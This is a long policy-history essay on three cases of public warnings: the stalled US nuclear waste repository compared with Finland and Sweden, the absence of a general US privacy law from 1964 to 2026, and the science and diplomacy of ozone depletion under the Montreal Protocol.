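At a fee of $0.001 per kilowatt-hour, the owner of a reactor that generates 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year owes about $7.9 million a year, or about $315 million over forty years. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year pays $10. Few people will fight a charge of that size, and collecting the money proved easier than building a repository.

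The repository put the whole burden on one place. In 1986 the Department of Energy chose three western sites for detailed study: Hanford, Washington; Deaf Smith County, Texas; and Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock in Nevada. It also suspended its search in the East, which undid much of the bargain that the two regions would share the burden. In December 1987 Congress amended the Nuclear Waste Policy Act to limit the department's study to Yucca Mountain.

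Congress had respectable reasons for narrowing the search to Yucca Mountain. Studying a single site in detail was expected to cost a billion dollars or more, and the department's own comparison in 1986 had ranked Yucca Mountain first. But the Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington State, while Nevada had two representatives and no nuclear power plants. The expense explains why Congress wanted to study fewer sites, but not why it removed the fallback options before anyone knew whether Yucca Mountain would work.

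### 1998 to 2014: a missed deadline and an abandoned project

The department took no fuel in 1998. Reactor owners sued, and the courts held that the government had broken its contracts. Courts award only the storage costs an owner has already incurred, so the same owners file new claims every few years. *DOE's Nuclear Waste Breach* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports on a fifth round of one such dispute, in which a federal appeals court upheld a $145 million award.

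Nevada vetoed the Yucca Mountain site in 2002 and Congress overrode the veto. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, ten years after it should have started taking spent fuel. Nevada's weakness in Congress had helped to bring the project to the state in 1987, but by 2008 Harry Reid of Nevada led the Senate majority, and the state's greater influence helped to stop it. Barack Obama had also opposed the project while running for president, and in 2010 his administration moved to withdraw the application. Congress soon stopped paying for the work. The department called the site unworkable but did not claim that it was unsafe.

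In 2013 a court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume its review. The commission's staff then concluded that the design would meet the long-term safety requirements, although the department still lacked rights to the land and water. The commission has never ruled on the licence. It spent $376 on the matter in June 2025 and had $208,718 left, according to its *Nuclear Waste Fund Expenditures* (2025).

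Reactor owners stopped paying the fee in 2014. A federal appeals court had found that the department could not justify charging for disposal after suspending its only disposal project (American Nuclear Society, *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion*, 2024).

### Who pays for the delay

The fund kept growing without the fee. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives a balance of $51.4 billion on 30 September 2025, up $1.9 billion in a year, almost entirely from interest and other investment income. The American Nuclear Society puts the 2024 balance at $52.2 billion, but that figure seems to include fees that some owners still owe. Counted the same way, the 2025 balance is about $54.2 billion.

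| In billions of dollars, at the end of September | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund balance, without fees still owed | 49.5 | 51.4 |
| Fund balance, with fees still owed | 52.2 | 54.2 |
| Damages paid so far | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| Estimated damages still to come | 37.6 to 44.5 | More than 38 |

For the 2025 damages, the Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE Agency Financial Report* (2025) records payments of $1.1 billion during the year. The estimate of future payments comes from the Energy Communities Alliance, a group of local governments near the department's sites, which cites the fund's 2025 audit. The government has paid more in damages for failing to take the fuel than the $11.5 billion it has spent on the disposal programme since 1983, although neither total allows for inflation.

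American power reactors have produced more than 90,000 metric tons of spent fuel and add roughly 2,000 tons a year. NARUC, the national association of state utility regulators, counts more than 100 sites in 39 states that store spent fuel or high-level waste. Even if Yucca Mountain were finished, it could not take all the spent fuel, because the law limits it to 70,000 tons until another repository opens.

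Damages of a billion dollars a year put little pressure on the department to do its job because the Treasury pays them from the Judgment Fund, a standing account for court awards and settlements against the government. Congress does not vote on the individual payments, and the department does not repay them. The department lists the payments in its accounts under "Costs Not Assigned to Programs", with a matching entry for money from elsewhere in the government.

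If the department spent $300 million from its own budget on a storage site that prevented $500 million in damages, taxpayers would save a net $200 million. But the department would have $300 million less for its other work, and the $500 million saving would go to an account that it never had to fill. Members of Congress have a similar reason to wait. Spending from the Nuclear Waste Fund needs an appropriation, which competes with other programmes, whereas the government pays the damages automatically. In fiscal 2025 the damages were about fifty times the $22 million of programme spending in the fund's accounts. The department still spends part of its nuclear waste money on guarding and maintaining the empty Yucca Mountain site, according to its 2026 budget request (Department of Energy, 2025).

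The department has also reduced its exposure to future claims. The American Nuclear Society's *Amended DOE standard contract reduces SNF responsibility, report says* describes how the department has, since the 2000s, offered owners of new plants a contract that weakens its duty to take their spent fuel. This limits the bill for taxpayers but also reduces the little pressure that the lawsuits create.

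### Finland, Sweden and New Mexico

Finland and Sweden have got much further than the United States with similar knowledge and less convenient geology, which suggests that science was not the main American obstacle. Neither country has suitable salt, so both plan to seal spent fuel in copper canisters, pack clay around them and bury them more than 400 metres down in hard, ancient rock.

In Finland, reactor owners must dispose of their waste at their own expense, and a municipality can refuse to host the repository. In 1983 the government set a target of starting disposal around 2020. Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear plant, agreed to host the repository in 2000, and parliament approved the plan the next year. Posiva, a company the reactor owners set up to dispose of the waste, applied for an operating licence in 2021. In 2024 it began a trial run of the repository, called Onkalo, using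 canisters without spent fuel.

In Sweden, protesters blocked test drilling in the 1980s, and the reactor owners' waste company, SKB, began looking for volunteer municipalities instead. Two in the north let SKB study them but voted against going further, in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left. Two others that already had nuclear plants then competed for the repository. The companies promised investment to both, with the larger share going to the loser, so neither council had to fear getting nothing. SKB chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. In 2018 an environmental court advised the government not to approve the plan until SKB had answered doubts about whether the copper canisters would corrode. The government approved it in 2022, and construction began in January 2025. SKB does not expect to bury any fuel until the late 2030s.

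The United States has opened one deep repository. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico, has taken defence waste since 1999, mostly tools, clothing and sludge contaminated with plutonium. Carlsbad was losing mining jobs and wanted the plant. The state government was warier, and it sued and won a say in how the plant would run. Congress barred high-level waste and spent fuel from the site. The plant closed for almost three years after a drum burst and released radiation in 2014. It only partly supports the Academy's 1957 advice, because its waste gives off much less heat than spent fuel does.

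| | Who must build it | Who can refuse | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, spent fuel | Department of Energy | The state, unless Congress overrides it | Reactor customers, with taxpayers paying for delay | No repository |
| Finland | Reactor owners' company | The municipality | Reactor owners | Trial run from 2024 |
| Sweden | Reactor owners' company | The municipality, with a narrow exception | Reactor owners | Under construction from 2025 |
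| New Mexico, defence waste | Department of Energy | No formal veto, but the state issues a permit | Taxpayers | Open since 1999 |

Local consent, the usual explanation for the Nordic success, can't be the whole explanation, because American towns have often consented too. Lyons mostly wanted its repository, and so did the leaders of Nye County, where Yucca Mountain stands. The opposition that mattered came from state governments. Texas and New Mexico have also rejected proposed commercial storage sites for spent fuel (Rampal 2026). Finland and Sweden have no equivalent of a state that can fight the national government for thirty years. They are also small countries that asked towns with reactors to take waste from a handful of plants. Nevada had no reactors and would have taken waste from most of the country.

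The countries also differ in who is responsible for the work, and this difference is probably important. If Posiva or SKB falls behind schedule, its owners have to keep paying for storage and for the company itself, whereas the United States agency pays almost nothing for its own delays. The comparison cannot separate the effect of this difference from the effects of size and local consent, but it is strong evidence against the idea that nobody knew what to do.

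Most other countries are also far behind Finland. According to the industry's summary in *Used Nuclear Fuel* (McCullum, 2025), France has chosen a site that it plans to open in 2040, China has chosen one that it plans to open in 2041, and Japan is still looking. Canada chose a site in 2024 after a long search for communities willing to host it.

### Is delay cheap?

Many engineers would say that this history exaggerates a minor problem. After a few years in a cooling pool, spent fuel can be moved into casks, which are sealed steel canisters inside thick concrete, where air cools it without pumps. No American has died from radiation released by one of these casks. In 2014 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that storage could safely continue indefinitely if the casks were replaced about once a century. Rampal calls nuclear waste one of society's "more tractable" waste problems.

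Delaying a repository by another year can also cost taxpayers little or nothing. If a repository would cost $50 billion and money earns 2% a year after inflation (both hypothetical but reasonable figures), postponing it for a year saves $1 billion, close to what the government paid in damages in fiscal 2025. The damages would not stop as soon as a repository opened, because moving the fuel would take decades.

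The argument for waiting is good for one year, and perhaps for fifty, but it is weaker for the life of the waste. Replacing the casks every century for 10,000 years means doing it a hundred times, and each time a government or company must have the money, skills and interest to do it. A repository is meant to stay safe after everyone has forgotten about it. If each generation finds that another short delay costs little, none of them will build a repository. This is ordinary political short-sightedness, even though each decision to wait may be reasonable.

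Delay also puts the burden of storage on places that never agreed to it. At San Onofre, a closed Californian plant that stopped producing electricity in 2012, more than 1,600 tons of spent fuel sit 100 feet from the Pacific, according to the *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station 2026 Report* (Office of Representative Mike Levin, 2026). All of it is now in dry storage, which is an improvement on the pools that used to hold it, but it has nowhere else to go. Levin has helped to secure nearly $250 million since 2019 for managing spent fuel and moving it off such sites, which suggests that having the waste nearby can motivate a politician more than payments from the Judgment Fund do.

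Commercial spent fuel has done little physical harm so far, and it has not contaminated whole regions as Hatch described. The harm has mostly been expense, lost trust and the continued lack of a repository. The objection does not apply to liquid defence waste, where delay has been unsafe and expensive.

### 2026: asking states to volunteer

The federal government is again looking for willing hosts. In January 2026 the Department of Energy's *Request for Information* (2026) asked states whether they wanted a "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus", a site that would combine stages of the fuel cycle such as making fuel, reprocessing it and disposing of waste. *DOE solicits information from states on nuclear lifecycle hubs* (Rorie, 2026) reports that at least one person following the programme thought this package could attract states more than a request to take waste alone. The plan resembles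 Sweden's approach of pairing the burden of waste with benefits, but on a much larger scale.

Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho signed memorandums with the Department of Energy in July. KUER's *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that all five agreed to accept waste from around the country in exchange for federal help and jobs. The department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* describes a looser commitment, in which the states would keep exploring whether to become hosts. Patel's *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (2026) reports that the department chose those three states at the start of December to begin drafting host agreements.

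State governments blocked several earlier projects, so having governors volunteer is a real change, but a governor's offer isn't the same as local consent. Kingfisher, a Cherokee activist writing from Oklahoma, objects in *Catching the Nuclear Waste Hot Potato* (2026) that the governor volunteered the state to take the country's reactor waste. A repository also takes longer to build than any governor stays in office, and a successor may disagree. The law still names Yucca Mountain as the only site the department may develop as a repository for spent fuel, so permanent disposal at a campus would probably need a new act of Congress. *Oklahoma Lands Federal Nuclear Innovation Campus* (The Oklahoma City Focal, 2026) reports that the department had not given a location, size or timetable for the Oklahoma site when it announced its choice.

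## Computer privacy: fifty years without a general United States law, 1964 to 2026

People began warning Congress about computer files of personal information in the mid-1960s. Congress stopped the government data bank that first alarmed the public, and in 1974 it regulated the government's own files. It put off deciding what private companies may do with personal information, and more than fifty years later it still hasn't passed a general law on the subject.

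Three books brought the subject to general readers. Vance Packard's *The Naked Society* (1964) described how employers, marketers, credit investigators and officials watched ordinary Americans. Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) defined privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and how much others learn about them. Arthur Miller, a law professor, warned in *The Assault on Privacy* (1971) that computers made it possible to keep a lifelong file on everyone.

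### The National Data Center, 1965 to 1970

In April 1965 a committee of social scientists under Richard Ruggles, a Yale economist, proposed a federal center that would preserve government statistics and make them available to researchers. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) reports that the committee found 20 agencies with more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. A standard card held 80 characters, so all the cards held at most 8 gigabytes, less than a cheap phone can now store. Researchers often could not get the data or even find out what existed.

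Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the president's Bureau of the Budget, argued that year that linking the records mattered more than storing them. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether job training raises incomes has to match training records with tax records for the same people. If the names are left in, the same matching produces a file on an individual. Linking therefore made the center both useful and dangerous, and its supporters had given the danger very little thought.

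In July 1966, a House subcommittee under Cornelius Gallagher held hearings on the plan. Its supporters could not explain how the center would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. Gallagher eventually listed five dangers: errors in the data, distortions from faulty machines, misuse by staff, misuse by people who accessed the files remotely, and breaches of confidentiality. He accepted that nobody intended to build dossiers, but he worried about what "an innocent statistical center could turn into" as officials added more information over the years. Packard testified that Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency".

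Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation who had done early work on computer networks, warned that separate computer systems, once joined by communication lines, could do the same harm as a single center without anyone deciding to build one. His warning has held up better than most of the testimony. He wanted engineers to design safeguards before linked systems spread.

The press was almost uniformly hostile, and Dunn later called his neglect of privacy "a gigantic oversight". In February 1967 the budget director agreed that the center would hold only summaries and samples. His staff drafted a bill, but nobody introduced it. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until its planners had worked out how to protect privacy, and by 1970 the budget office had stopped work on it.

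The government's response to the warning protected privacy less than it seemed to. A Senate survey that began in 1966 found more than three billion records on individuals in federal files, and agencies could already match one another's records. Ruggles had argued that a central system could sometimes protect people better than scattered files. Researchers also lost a tool that might have improved public policy.

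### The Fair Information Practices and the Privacy Act

In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed five principles as a remedy in its report *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*. They became known as the Fair Information Practices. The table paraphrases them from *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), by the Senate Committee on Government Operations. The second column gives the matching rules in the Privacy Act of 1974, which Bushkin and Schaen (1975) describe in *History of the Privacy Act of 1974*.

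| Principle | Rule for federal agencies |
|---|---|
| Nobody may keep a secret system of personal records. | Agencies publish a notice of every system. |
| People can find out what their record contains and how others use it. | People can see and copy their records and ask who has received them. |
| People can stop others from using information for a new purpose without consent. | Agencies need written consent for uses that are incompatible with the original purpose. |
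| People can correct their records. | Agencies must consider corrections and review refusals. |
| Record-keepers must make sure that data are reliable and take precautions against misuse. | Records must be accurate, relevant, timely and complete, and agencies must keep them secure. |

The Act weakened the third principle by allowing "routine uses" without consent. A routine use had to be compatible with the reason for collecting the information, but agencies wrote their own lists of such uses.

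The advisory committee had also wanted its code to apply to all automated systems of personal data, in business as well as government, and to let people sue violators for damages, individually or as a group. Congress left private companies out of the Act and has argued about the right to sue ever since.

The Watergate scandal helped the Act pass. It was a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm that puts a known problem on the political agenda. Congress had learned that officials had misused tax files and spied on political opponents. National Journal Reports (1974) quoted a view that the scandal made it easier to win other members' interest and votes. President Ford signed the Act less than five months after Richard Nixon resigned. But because the scandal was about government, it did much less to build support for regulating companies.

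### How companies and a privacy agency dropped out

The main Senate bill originally covered every public or private organisation that kept a system of personal records. A Federal Privacy Board would have supervised them, with the power to order violators to stop. Congress removed both features within about six months.

| Version of the bill, 1974 | Private companies | Privacy body |
|---|---|---|
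| Senate bill as introduced | Covered | Board with power to give orders |
| Senate bill after committee | Mostly left out, but had to take people off mailing lists on request | Permanent commission that could investigate and advise |
| House bill | Left out | None |
| Final Act | Left out, apart from some contractors | Temporary study commission |

According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations, business representatives objected that Congress had held too few hearings on the private sector, that a law on credit reports already existed, and that the bill would be prohibitively expensive. The committee put off the decision, saying it lacked the time and staff to gather evidence and draft rules for companies. It also thought it had too little evidence to justify a regulator and expected industry to cooperate voluntarily.

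Business lobbying was therefore part of the reason, but some supporters of privacy law gave similar advice. Westin opposed covering everyone because the government would have had to register and regulate "many tens or hundreds of thousands of files". Elliot Richardson, the former cabinet secretary who had set up the 1973 advisory committee, also thought Congress needed more evidence about particular industries.

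Congress did have some evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that the five largest credit-reporting companies had files on 54 million people. Gallagher's subcommittee had also held hearings on credit bureaus in 1968. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Privacy Act of 1974* (1974) links those hearings to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. But Congress had spent far more of the previous decade investigating the government than investigating companies, which made the case for delay more persuasive.

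Congress dropped the permanent commission in the last weeks of the session. The administration opposed it, and the House bill had no equivalent. Congress was about to adjourn, so members and their staffs settled the differences between the bills informally, without a conference committee. They replaced the commission with a seven-member panel that would study the subject for two years. They also dropped the rule on mailing lists and asked the panel to study that too.

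Westin had warned the senators that delay would be expensive, because organisations would build large systems without safeguards and then find them too costly and too important to change. One of the committee's own decisions was already an example. The original bill restricted the use of Social Security numbers as general identity numbers, but the committee removed the restriction by 8 votes to 1 after agencies, banks and other businesses complained about the cost of reprogramming their computers.

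The Privacy Protection Study Commission made 162 recommendations in its 1977 report. *Privacy Protection* (Relyea, 2004) records that these included a permanent, independent privacy body and laws applying fair information practices to credit, banking, insurance and medical care. Members of Congress introduced about 200 bills based on the report. The attempt to regulate insurance and medical records failed at the end of the 1979–1980 Congress, and the strong opposition discouraged further attempts for several years.

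The commission gathered evidence and recommended much of what Congress had put off, but Congress still did not act. This suggests that a lack of evidence was not the main obstacle. But the commission favoured separate laws for each industry, so its report only partly supported a general law.

### One industry at a time

Congress later passed privacy laws for cable television in 1984, video rentals in 1988, drivers' records in 1994, health records in 1996, children's data online in 1998 and financial companies in 1999. Several followed an event that members could easily imagine happening to themselves or their families. The video law came after a newspaper published the rental history of Robert Bork, a nominee to the Supreme Court. The law on drivers' records followed the murder of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer by a stalker who had used California's records to find her.

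Whether these laws protect information often depends on who holds it. A hospital must keep a diagnosis confidential, but federal health rules generally do not apply when the patient types the same diagnosis into a search engine. Businesses that barely existed in the 1990s, such as social networks, fell largely outside the sector laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, mostly by holding companies to their own privacy promises.

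Congress was still working this way in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reports a House agreement on children's online safety that included rules on privacy and data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026) describes a proposed rewrite of the financial privacy rules.

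### Three general bills, 2022 to 2026

Congress came closest to a general law with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker and a Californian, said it did not guarantee the protections Californians already had. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the relevant Senate committee, thought its enforcement was too weak.

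In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, released a compromise called the American Privacy Rights Act. A later draft dropped its civil rights provisions, so civil rights groups withdrew their support. House Republican leaders opposed the bill for other reasons. The committee was due to vote on it on 27 June 2024 but cancelled the session shortly before it began.

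House Republicans then wrote their own bill, which John Joyce introduced on 22 April 2026. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*, trace it to a working group that the committee's new chairman, Brett Guthrie, set up in February 2025. The comparison below mostly follows *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) by ITIF, a think tank that generally prefers light regulation of technology and supports the 2026 bill.

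| | 2022 bill | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaces state privacy laws | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Lets individuals sue | In some cases | In some cases | No |
| Limit on collecting data | Strict | Strict | Looser, as in most state laws |
| Furthest stage | Approved by House committee | Committee vote cancelled | Subcommittee hearing |

The first row concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The second concerns the private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company for breaking a law without waiting for a regulator.

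At the subcommittee hearing on 3 June, Republicans said that different laws in 22 states confused businesses and left people elsewhere unprotected. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the bill would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and stop Californians from deleting their information from every data broker in one step. Two Republicans also doubted whether people really consent to data collection online, and one of them, Cliff Bentz, said he often scrolls through privacy policies and clicks "yes".

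HB8413 was still in committee at the end of August 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB8413*, 2026). Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP called the chance of any general privacy law passing that year "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026). Congress had not passed one by early December.

### Why each new state law raises the stakes

Businesses and most Republicans want a federal privacy law to fully override state laws and give individuals no right to sue, whereas privacy groups and most Democrats want the reverse. The obvious compromise is to give businesses a single national rule and individuals the right to sue. The bills of 2022 and 2024 were versions of this compromise.

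The number of states that already have privacy laws determines whether both sides gain from a federal law that replaces those laws and lets people sue. In a simple invented example, businesses gain 1 point for each state law replaced and lose 12 points because people can sue. With *n* state laws, their total is *n* − 12. The privacy side gains 1 point for each of the 50 − *n* states that had no law and 10 points for the right to sue, but loses 2 points for each state law replaced. Its total is (50 − *n*) + 10 − 2*n*, or 60 − 3*n*.

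| State laws | Gain to businesses | Gain to privacy side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −7 | 45 |
| 15 | 3 | 15 |
| 22 | 10 | −6 |

Businesses and the privacy side both gain from a federal deal only when there are between 13 and 19 state laws. Businesses would rather have no deal when there are 5, and the privacy side would rather have no deal when there are 22. Each new state law makes preemption more valuable to businesses and a bigger loss for the privacy side, and the failure to pass a federal law encourages more states to write their own.

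A deal is still possible with 22 state laws if businesses offer more. Suppose they accept a stricter limit on collecting data, so that they lose 8 points and the privacy side gains 8. Each side then comes out 2 points ahead. But the combined gain is 48 − 2*n*, so it falls to zero at 24 state laws. The 2026 bill instead offered the privacy side less than the two earlier bills had.

Real state laws differ much more than this example allows. ITIF notes that almost none includes a private right of action and that most use the same looser limit on collecting data as the 2026 bill. Privacy groups would lose little if Congress replaced those laws, but much more if it replaced the strong laws of a few states, above all California, which has its own privacy agency and elects 52 of the 435 members of the House. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer whom Quinlan interviewed, attributes some of the past failures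 to members from California and other states who opposed preemption.

Congress could instead set a minimum standard and let states go further, as it did for health and financial records. Businesses would then still face different rules in different states, so they would have less reason to support it. (State laws on artificial intelligence have since caused a similar dispute over preemption.)

The lack of a general law may be due to privacy's low priority as well as to bargaining. Saunders also said that members of Congress rank the economy, immigration and national security above privacy. Voters who are mildly unhappy about how their data is handled rarely choose a candidate for that reason.

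### What Europe did with similar principles

The West German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970. It covered the state's own administration and created a commissioner to supervise it. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, which also covered companies. Anyone who wanted to keep a computer file on people needed a licence from a new Data Inspection Board. A year later, Congress removed both the coverage of companies and the supervisory board from its own bill. Westin's objection to regulating every file turned out to have some merit, and Sweden relaxed its licensing rules in the 1980s.

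In 1995 a European Union directive required every member country to apply common data protection rules to government and business and to have an independent supervisor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. It gives businesses a largely uniform law, because it applies directly in every member country, and gives individuals the right to sue for compensation. Congress has failed to agree on roughly the same compromise between businesses and individuals.

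Differences between national laws helped produce agreement in Europe. A country with strict rules could stop companies from sending data to one with weak rules. In 1989 the French regulator refused to let Fiat send staff records to Italy, which then had no data protection law, until the company promised to protect them. Companies that wanted to move data freely thus had a reason to accept fairly strict common rules. An American state has much less power to stop data from crossing its borders, so companies have less to gain from a strict national law. Europeans' memories of dictatorships that kept files on their citizens probably mattered too, and Europe had fewer large internet companies to object.

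Enforcement has been slower than intended, partly because the Irish regulator has to lead many of the cases against large American companies. The regulator has still imposed some large fines, including one of €1.2 billion on Meta, Facebook's owner, in 2023.

### How good was the foresight?

Gallagher's list of dangers was largely accurate. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office, and in 2017 the credit bureau Equifax lost data on about 147 million. Leaks in 2013 revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting telephone records in bulk. The more extreme predictions, such as the "dictatorship of data banks" that Miller warned the Senate about in 1974, have not come true.

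Most of the warnings in 1966 were wrong about how the harm would happen. They described a central government computer, but the data ended up in many linked systems, as Baran had expected. The warnings also came early, since in 1967 the Census Bureau thought it impossible to match most government statistical records using the files and computers it had. But some harms were already under way. In the late 1960s the Army put information about civilians' political activities into at least four computers.

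The biggest gap in the warnings concerned advertising. People in the 1960s feared that officials would force information out of them, and few imagined that billions of people would hand it over in return for free services. But the warnings did cover business. Packard wrote about marketers in 1964, and witnesses told the Senate in 1974 that the mailing-list industry existed "largely without the knowledge of the people who are providing the profit", which also fairly describes data brokers today.

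Fear of a government data bank also looks current again. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records so that they could find waste and fraud. *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026) announces a bill that would let Americans hold the administration accountable for how it handles their personal data.

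The warnings also came with a remedy that other countries adopted, so the lack of an American law is mainly an action failure. But the remedy relied heavily on people checking their own files and giving consent, which is manageable with a few agencies but not with hundreds of companies. Europe has the same difficulty with its cookie notices. Tech Policy Press' *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises* objects that the 2026 bill would not even ban designs that manipulate people's choices.

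### Was it reasonable not to pass a general law?

Some economists would say Congress was right to wait. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the arrival of new ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology companies just after the law took effect. Websites mostly dropped the smaller companies, which made the market about 17% more concentrated and may have helped some of the large companies the law was meant to restrain.

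The drop in outside companies is also evidence of a benefit, since fewer businesses were receiving data about visitors. In a study of online travel companies, Aridor, Che and Salz found that the number of consumers a data company could observe fell by 12.5%, which suggests that many people used their new right to refuse tracking. Researchers can count missing apps more easily than they can measure the value of not being watched, and some of the lost apps may have depended on collecting data users would not knowingly have given. These studies are a good argument for a lighter law than the GDPR, but a weaker argument for having no general law.

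They also cannot explain the earlier decisions, because nobody had this European evidence before 2018. Congress gave up on the insurance and medical bills in 1980 because of opposition to them. Few people in Washington now defend the absence of a federal law. Even ITIF, which opposes a private right of action and strict limits on data collection, wants Congress to act quickly, because companies already pay to comply with a growing number of state laws.

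## Ozone loss, the year 2000 bug and false alarms: warnings that were acted on

People called for control of the atomic bomb, a repository for nuclear waste and a general privacy law, but did not get them at the time. The features these cases share may not have caused the failures, because warnings that people acted on may share them too. Two such warnings concerned the ozone layer and computers that could not handle the year 2000. False alarms also belong in the comparison, since a government that acts on warnings will sometimes spend money on problems that would never have occurred.

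### How chlorine destroys ozone

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers liked CFCs for spray cans and refrigerators because they are non-toxic and react with almost nothing. But this also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up over many years into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

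Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule. The second frees the chlorine atom to start again and uses up an oxygen atom that could have formed new ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in another compound.

This warning was based on theory and laboratory chemistry, since nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but some governments acted on it. Oregon banned CFC spray cans in 1975, and the United States banned nearly all of them in 1978, as did Sweden, Norway and Canada at around the same time. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and they were easy to replace because shops already sold pump sprays and cans with other propellants. World production of the main CFCs fell for several years, but it rose again in the 1980s as manufacturers used more of them in refrigerators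 and foam and as solvents.

### Models that missed the ozone hole

Scientists kept revising their forecasts. The US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at about the same rate.

| Year of estimate | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

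The forecast was therefore most reassuring just before May 1985, when Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors.

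The models left out reactions on the surface of cloud particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere sits in compounds that do not attack ozone. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, explains that in the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the harmless compounds into forms that release chlorine atoms when sunlight returns in spring.

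Judged by the five questions about a warning, Molina and Rowland were right about the harm, partly right about the mechanism, and named a remedy, to stop releasing CFCs. They and later modellers were wrong about the timing and scale. They expected a gradual loss over many decades, mostly high in the stratosphere, but the worst damage came within about ten years, at lower altitudes over Antarctica.

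Diplomats adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had agreed on what caused the ozone hole. Some still blamed natural changes in the winds, and the aircraft measurements that gave firm evidence that chlorine was responsible became public about two weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had played no part in the formal case for the treaty, although it's hard to believe that it had no effect on the mood.

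### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The original treaty only required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used to fight fires. Its most important feature was probably a rule that let members tighten the cuts by a vote that bound everyone, without each country ratifying the change. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

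The small number of CFC producers is a weaker explanation for the treaty's success than people usually assume. The other usual explanations are available substitutes, trade penalties and payments to poorer countries. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and this concentration made the industry easy to regulate but also easy to organise. The oil and lead industries defeated the American lead tax of 1970 partly because its costs fell on a few firms, and the CFC producers also lobbied against controls for years. They changed their position in 1986. By then they feared that Congress or the courts would impose rules on American firms alone, whereas a treaty would also bind their European competitors.

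CFC substitutes were on sale for spray cans but not for most refrigerators and air conditioners. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and revived it once regulation looked likely again. So the substitutes resulted partly from the decision to act.

Under the trade penalties, members could not trade CFCs, or some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Suppose a country saves $50 million a year by staying out but loses $1 million a year in trade for each country that joins. With 20 members, it still gains $30 million a year by staying out, but with 60 it loses $10 million. Penalties of this kind can bring in the last hundred countries, but the first twenty must have joined for other reasons.

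The United States, at least, had a strong reason to join early. In the late 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, even if no other country took part. The exact figures depend on how the agency valued lives over more than a century, but the gap is so wide that the benefits would exceed the costs even if the estimates contained large errors. Ozone loss was therefore hardly a collective action problem for the United States.

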